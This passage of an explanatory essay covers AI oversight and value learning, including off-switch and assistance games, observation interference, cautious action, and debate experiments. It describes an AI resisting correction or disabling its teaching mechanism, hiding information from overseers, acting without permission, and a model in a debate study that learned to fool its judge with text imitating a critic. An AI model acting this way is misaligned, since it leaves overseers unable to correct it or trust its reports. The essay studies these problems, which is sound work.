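2. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose, z⁺, with those along worse ones, z⁻. They looked for the simplest direction v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, and treated each such direction as a possible concept. For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.
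3. They used positions that illustrated each concept to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in them, and tested it on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed a further 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied the continuations AlphaZero had chosen, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

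| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster initially solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

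Some of the improvement may have come from the grandmasters looking harder for surprising moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, rather than from learning particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, examples of a concept helped more than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not make this comparison with the grandmasters.

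Habit may explain some of the difficulty. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed the right move in a later puzzle based on the same concept.

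The study is good evidence that experts can learn some of an AI's extra concepts. It can't show what share of such concepts is learnable, because the researchers selected those that another network could learn. No one had to put the concepts into words, either. Schut and colleagues say that even someone who has seen the solutions may not be able to tell exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Overseers who learned a concept this way might be able to predict an AI's choices without being able to explain them.

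Chess is also very different from human values. AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same rules and definition of winning, so a player who doubts a new idea can test it in a game. If an AI had an unfamiliar concept of human wellbeing, people might learn to predict exactly when it would apply the concept and still disagree about whether the results were good, because they would have no agreed test like checkmate to settle the question.

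### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, has also proposed coining words for concepts that people and machines don't share. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. For example, OpenAI researchers called a neuron they found in a network a "sentiment neuron". Calling the machine's concept "sentiment-M" would remind everyone that it probably differs from the human one. The factory's overseers could likewise say that their AI makes "diamond-M", and leave open whether that includes moissanite.

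Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will remove the need for new words. They expect machines that surpass people to have more concepts that people lack. People could describe each concept at length in existing words, but a single word is easier to use and combine with others.

Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by adding words to Gemma, a language model from Google. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new words, so the model behaved exactly as before unless someone used one. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. One made it much more likely to write answers of the requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the second word, when Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, it usually guessed 5 or 7. Even 100 of its guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, while ten random guesses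 would have a 69% chance. With the word, Gemma needed far fewer guesses to find the number.

Another word was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people, which is the direction overseers need. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers it wrote when asked to be "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to those it wrote when asked to be "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which helped reveal that it tends to give refusals low scores.

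This is a small effect in a model that learned from human writing, and people already have the concept of a refusal. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. If the factory's AI has a concept with no short translation, a new word would make that concept easier to talk about, but people would still have to learn what it covers.

### Indeterminacy of translation

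The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that behaviour could settle what a foreign word refers to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and each reading of "gavagai" fits the speakers' answers under some translation of "same". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

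Wentworth and Lorell mention Quine to make the point that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. They observe that language works anyway. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out every strange meaning, so they must have narrowed down the possibilities before they hear the word. A more general reply to Quine is that translation requires only success in shared activities. If people can hunt and cook together using the word "gavagai", they don't need to decide whether it means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

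This reply is convincing for rabbits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts. It is weaker for "diamond" and "passes the probe", which apply to the same things only until silicon enters the gas. A laboratory test could distinguish these two translations, though, so the difficulty is an ordinary lack of evidence rather than Quine's indeterminacy.

Shared practice is least helpful when people care about a difference that nobody can observe. Suppose a machine could imitate a person perfectly without being conscious, and an AI's concept of "person" included such machines. People could work with this AI for years and never notice the misunderstanding, even if the AI treated replacing someone with such a machine as no loss.

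## Overseeing a system that learns human values

A misunderstanding like that is harder to correct if the AI learned its values from the same people who check its work. *Value learning* means designing an AI to infer from people's behaviour, feedback or statements what they want, and to act on that. The overseers then use the same judgement to teach the AI what to aim for and to test it.

Suppose the crystal factory's AI has a fixed goal of making diamond, and one stone in a hundred comes out as moissanite by accident. If the overseers' probe can't tell the difference, they will accept the bad stone. Now suppose the AI learns its goal from which stones the overseers accept. It will learn from each accepted moissanite that moissanite is fine, and if moissanite is cheaper to grow, it may stop making diamond altogether. The overseers would keep accepting every stone. More feedback would only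 repeat the mistake. The designers could account for the overseers' mistaken belief only if they had thought of moissanite themselves.

Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system that optimises some variables and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. For example, if nobody gives feedback about solvent, the AI may use enormous amounts of it to gain a little more diamond.

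The AI might also resist further teaching. If it currently values stones that pass the probe, it can predict that better feedback would change its goal and lead it to make fewer of them. That outcome is worse by its current values, so it has a reason to disable the mechanism people use to teach it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people modify it or switch it off.

### The assistance game

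One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI has to learn this from what the person does. It has no reason to protect its current guess, because a correction helps it earn more of the reward it is already trying to maximise.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to shutdown in 2017. In their off-switch game, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The AI doesn't know u, the action's value to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[u] on average. A person who knows u will allow the action if u is positive and otherwise switch the AI off, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] or 0.

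For example, suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that a new furnace schedule is worth 10 to its overseers and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If it gives a 99% chance that the schedule is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the AI would not ask if interrupting the overseers reduced the value of waiting by even 0.2.

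### When the person and the AI see different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. Another program has written code for the job, and the AI knows whether this code is of the legacy or the modern type, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both players, and not running it is worth 0:

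| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

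The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest that the two can achieve without talking. So an AI should sometimes act without permission, even if it shares the person's goal exactly and the person is perfectly rational.

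The conflict disappears if the AI can send one message telling the person which type of code it has. The person can then approve only the two good cases, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2 even though the AI always waits. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows, or if the AI can pass on everything it has observed.

Partial improvements in what the person can see or what the AI can communicate can, however, make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the person the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the AI asks less often under the best strategy. Giving the AI a few more possible messages can also reduce deference. These results describe a game with one round, a rational person and free feedback, and it is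 unclear how often such cases arise in practice.

When an AI acts without asking its overseers a question, they can't tell from that alone why it didn't ask. It may know that legacy code does little harm, or it may be pursuing a different goal. An opaque AI can't easily solve this by sharing what it knows. It could send its overseers millions of numbers, but if they can't interpret the numbers, they are no better informed than the person who doesn't know the type of code.

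### Hiding information in order to help

A well-meaning AI may also have reasons to keep information from people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines *observation interference* as taking an action that leaves a person less informed than another action with the same effects on the world would.

Their first example is encouraging. An AI installs software, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that doesn't keep a log unless the AI turns it on. Running an experiment with the software is worth 1 to the person if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so an AI that shares the person's goal turns the log on. By contrast, earlier work by Lang and colleagues showed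 that training on human ratings can reward an AI for hiding error messages.

But the ideal assistant also hides things in some games, for three different reasons:

- It may know something that it can't say. If a person is about to choose from a list of software versions, and only the AI knows which ones will work, its best move is to remove the others from the list.
- It may want to learn what the person prefers. By making two similar computers look different, it can find out from the person's choice which kind to book in future.
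- It may want to prevent mistakes. People are more likely to choose wrongly when the options seem close in value.

In an example of the third kind, one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. Suppose that a person who expects the settings to differ in value by d picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This probability is 73% when d is 1, 98% when d is 4 and 99.9% when d is 7. A person then gets an average payoff of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

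Two-way communication would remove the first two reasons. But communication takes time, and Emmons and colleagues expect that people and AI systems will sometimes fail to understand each other. In their simulation of a choice between five products, the AI gained nothing by hiding products if it had no private information, but it did best by hiding more of them as its private information grew. An AI that knows far more than its overseers and can't explain it in their words would therefore have the strongest incentive to filter what they see.

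People can interpret a filtered list correctly if they know the rule the AI used to filter it. For example, if they know that the AI removes only versions that won't work, the shorter list is more useful than the full one. But someone who knew the AI's rule for every situation would already have solved much of the verification problem. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose any interference and let users override it, though an overseer would still have to trust the disclosure.

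### Asking about what the data leave open

If feedback doesn't settle a question about what people want, the AI could notice this and ask. Soares calls the noticing step *ambiguity identification*. In the factory, the AI would notice that its overseers had never judged a stone containing silicon.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes one method, called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"). The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. For example, the hypotheses "the overseers want diamond" and "the overseers want stones that pass the probe" agree about every stone made from pure methane. They disagree when silicon enters the gas, so the AI stops and asks. Under suitable conditions, the learner asks a limited number of questions and never makes a serious mistake.

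This approach depends mainly on one of the AI's hypotheses being correct. If the AI has no concept that matches "diamond", its hypotheses may all give the same wrong answer, and it will proceed without asking. Researchers have efficient methods of this kind only for simple sets of hypotheses. The overseers also have to know the answers, so asking them about a moissanite, which looks like a diamond, will not help unless they send it to a laboratory.

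A cautious AI may also ask too many questions. Soares imagines one that is learning to make people happy. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and its programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether people need brains. A good model of people would help it ask the important questions first, but it would then be relying on that model to decide where the model needs checking.

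### Acting cautiously across candidate values

An AI that can't ask could choose a plan that is acceptable whatever people turn out to want. The *minimax* version of this idea takes a set U of candidate utility functions and chooses the action a whose worst rating is highest:

maxₐ min_{u ∈ U} E[u | a].

Suppose that the factory's AI is considering three possible accounts of what its overseers want:

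| Plan | Only diamond matters | Clean groundwater matters too | Any use of a furnace is terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −10 | −100 |
| Half speed | 6 | 5 | −60 |
| Half speed with extra filters | 3 | 8 | −60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI considers only the first two accounts, it chooses half speed, whose worst rating is 5. This sensibly avoids the disaster that full speed might cause. But if the AI also considers the third account, it shuts the factory down, even if that account has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Because minimax ignores probabilities, one absurd candidate can determine the AI's choice. Removing absurd candidates requires judging which values are plausible.

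The rule also needs the ratings to be on a common scale. If the ratings in the first column were ten times as large, they would express the same preferences, but the AI choosing between the first two accounts would switch to extra filters. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the right scale. The rule offers no protection if the true account is missing from the list.

Designers can instead measure how cautious a system needs to be. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%, if new cases resemble old ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines related techniques with cautious action to obtain formal guarantees for AI agents as they work. Taylor and colleagues had objected that a 95% guarantee is too weak when a single error could be catastrophic, and that the world may stop resembling the data once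 an AI acts in it.

*Mild optimisation* is simpler. The AI stops searching when it finds a good enough plan. Because it compares fewer plans, it is less likely to come across a worthless one that is highly overrated, but it will usually miss the best plans.

The AI could also carry out only plans that look good in the overseers' own model of the world. This rule blocks plans that look good only because the overseers' goal was mistranslated. But it would also have blocked AlphaZero's bishop moves, whose purpose even grandmasters missed, and it can't reject a plan for a side effect that the overseers' model leaves out.

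### Smaller tasks and gradual trust

People can avoid many of these problems by giving the AI tasks whose results they can check. They might ask it for a furnace schedule, run the schedule themselves in a sealed test furnace, and send every stone to a laboratory. They would not need to understand the AI's model of crystals. But many of the most valuable tasks, such as improving people's lives, have no comparable test.

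Checking the result isn't enough if the AI controls how it achieves it. Soares gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Doctors could check whether the cancer was gone, but the goal doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. So the overseers also have to limit the AI's methods, for example by letting it propose treatments but not run a laboratory.

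They can then relax these limits in stages. After n clean audits, the fault rate is probably below about 3/n, as explained earlier, so the next stage of m similar jobs should contain at most about 3m/n faults on average. This bound is always 30 if each stage is ten times as long as the record before it, and 3 if each stage only doubles the record. How fast people can safely expand the AI's role depends on how many faults they could tolerate in one stage.

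This reasoning fails if a stage gives the AI new opportunities, such as control over the sensors. Value learning adds another problem, because the same overseers give the feedback and do the audits at every stage. If they can't recognise moissanite, the AI will pass each stage with a perfect record and gain more freedom to make it.

### Giving the overseer help

People can try to improve their own judgement of the AI's work instead of restricting the AI. Taylor and colleagues use the term *informed oversight* for the problem of training an AI to act in ways that its overseer can accurately assess. An overseer who is cleverer than the AI may still fail, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, an AI that writes novels could copy an obscure book and reword it slightly. A much more intelligent reader might never notice, although anyone who saw the two books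 side by side would.

Paul Christiano suggests having the AI produce a report along with each action. An AI that writes novels, for example, would list the books it had borrowed from, and its training would reward it for an informative report even if the report lowered the novel's score. It is hard to know what the report should contain. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not a message hidden in the text, and the overseers may not think to ask about other kinds of misconduct.

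*Iterated amplification* breaks hard questions into easier ones. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a bigger task by giving parts of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Repeating this should eventually produce one model that does the work of a huge tree of people, each handling a small piece.

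In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, each trying to win, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

A debate between two AIs can narrow a large dispute to a small one. Suppose one AI has written a complex change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a single step that uses a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

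In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits. The theorem concerns what ideal debaters could achieve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that such work ignores whether training would produce a model that has learned to give the right answers.

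### Experiments with debate

Someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually has no second AI to point out its mistakes. Researchers call this *consultancy*. One model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

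*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
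|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike in the study of coding agents, judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. About a quarter of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and 75% of those were right.

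AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but overseers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

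A judge may also respond to things other than the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

For a system that learns from its judge, the effect of training matters more than the result of one debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that never saw the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a copy of the model criticised the solution first, and that copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

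Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability may be the most useful result, because overseers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

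The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, though letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge. Both experiments used mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. Nobody knows whether debate training would work as well for questions about what people value.

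Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues examined four kinds of oversight, including debate. All four succeeded less often as the AI became stronger relative to its overseer.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters in 2020 showed that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where the error was. In their account, which TYPE III AUDIO reproduces, the researchers offered no fix and suggested that the problem may limit both debate and iterated amplification.

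Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack. Whichever step they pick will probably turn out to be true, and the judge will then side with the liar.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

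1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, until it reaches something that a person can judge.

If neither side knows where the flaw is, the prover can't identify a probability that is wrong, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a later version corrected by changing a definition.

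However, the new rules reject some good arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is unstable. If each step were 99.99% certain instead of 99.9%, the conclusion would be 90% likely instead of 37%. Rejecting such arguments is reasonable where the judgements are vague, as they often are in ethics. But a long mathematical proof also fails if a single step fails, and a person who could use only stable arguments would miss some true conclusions.

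### Difficult reasoning and foreign concepts

Debate and decomposition are designed for questions that are hard because they involve too many steps. Each step must end in something a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a short computation in the AI's own terms may become impossibly long when spelled out in steps that people can judge. A debate that explores only part of the longer version may still work, but that version must exist, and it may not if the AI's concept has no human equivalent.

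Debate can still help with some foreign concepts. If one AI says that a batch is diamond, its opponent can reply that the stones contain silicon and ask for a laboratory test of one. The judge doesn't need access to either AI's model of the world. But this works only if the opponent connects silicon with what the judge means by "diamond". Kenton and colleagues used one network for both debaters, so the two sides would probably share any mistranslation. If both took "diamond" to mean "passes the probe", neither would have a reason to object.

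Competition between debaters may even discourage translation. Suppose a new process causes a kind of harm that people have no concept for. A debater who tries to describe it has to teach the judge something unfamiliar in a few short statements, while its opponent can say that every known measure of safety is normal, and will often win. Informed oversight has a similar weakness, because a report can mention the harm only in words the overseer understands.

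Asking questions and acting cautiously can work even when the AI's model of the world is unfamiliar to humans, but only if the AI's hypotheses include the right one. Narrow tasks with independent checks depend least on translating the AI's concepts into human ones, since a laboratory can identify moissanite whatever the AI calls it. However, restricting the AI to such tasks protects people only against failures that the checks can detect, and it sacrifices much of what a value-learning system was meant to offer. Extending trust gradually limits how much harm can build up before anyone notices, but it does not help people detect harm they would otherwise miss.
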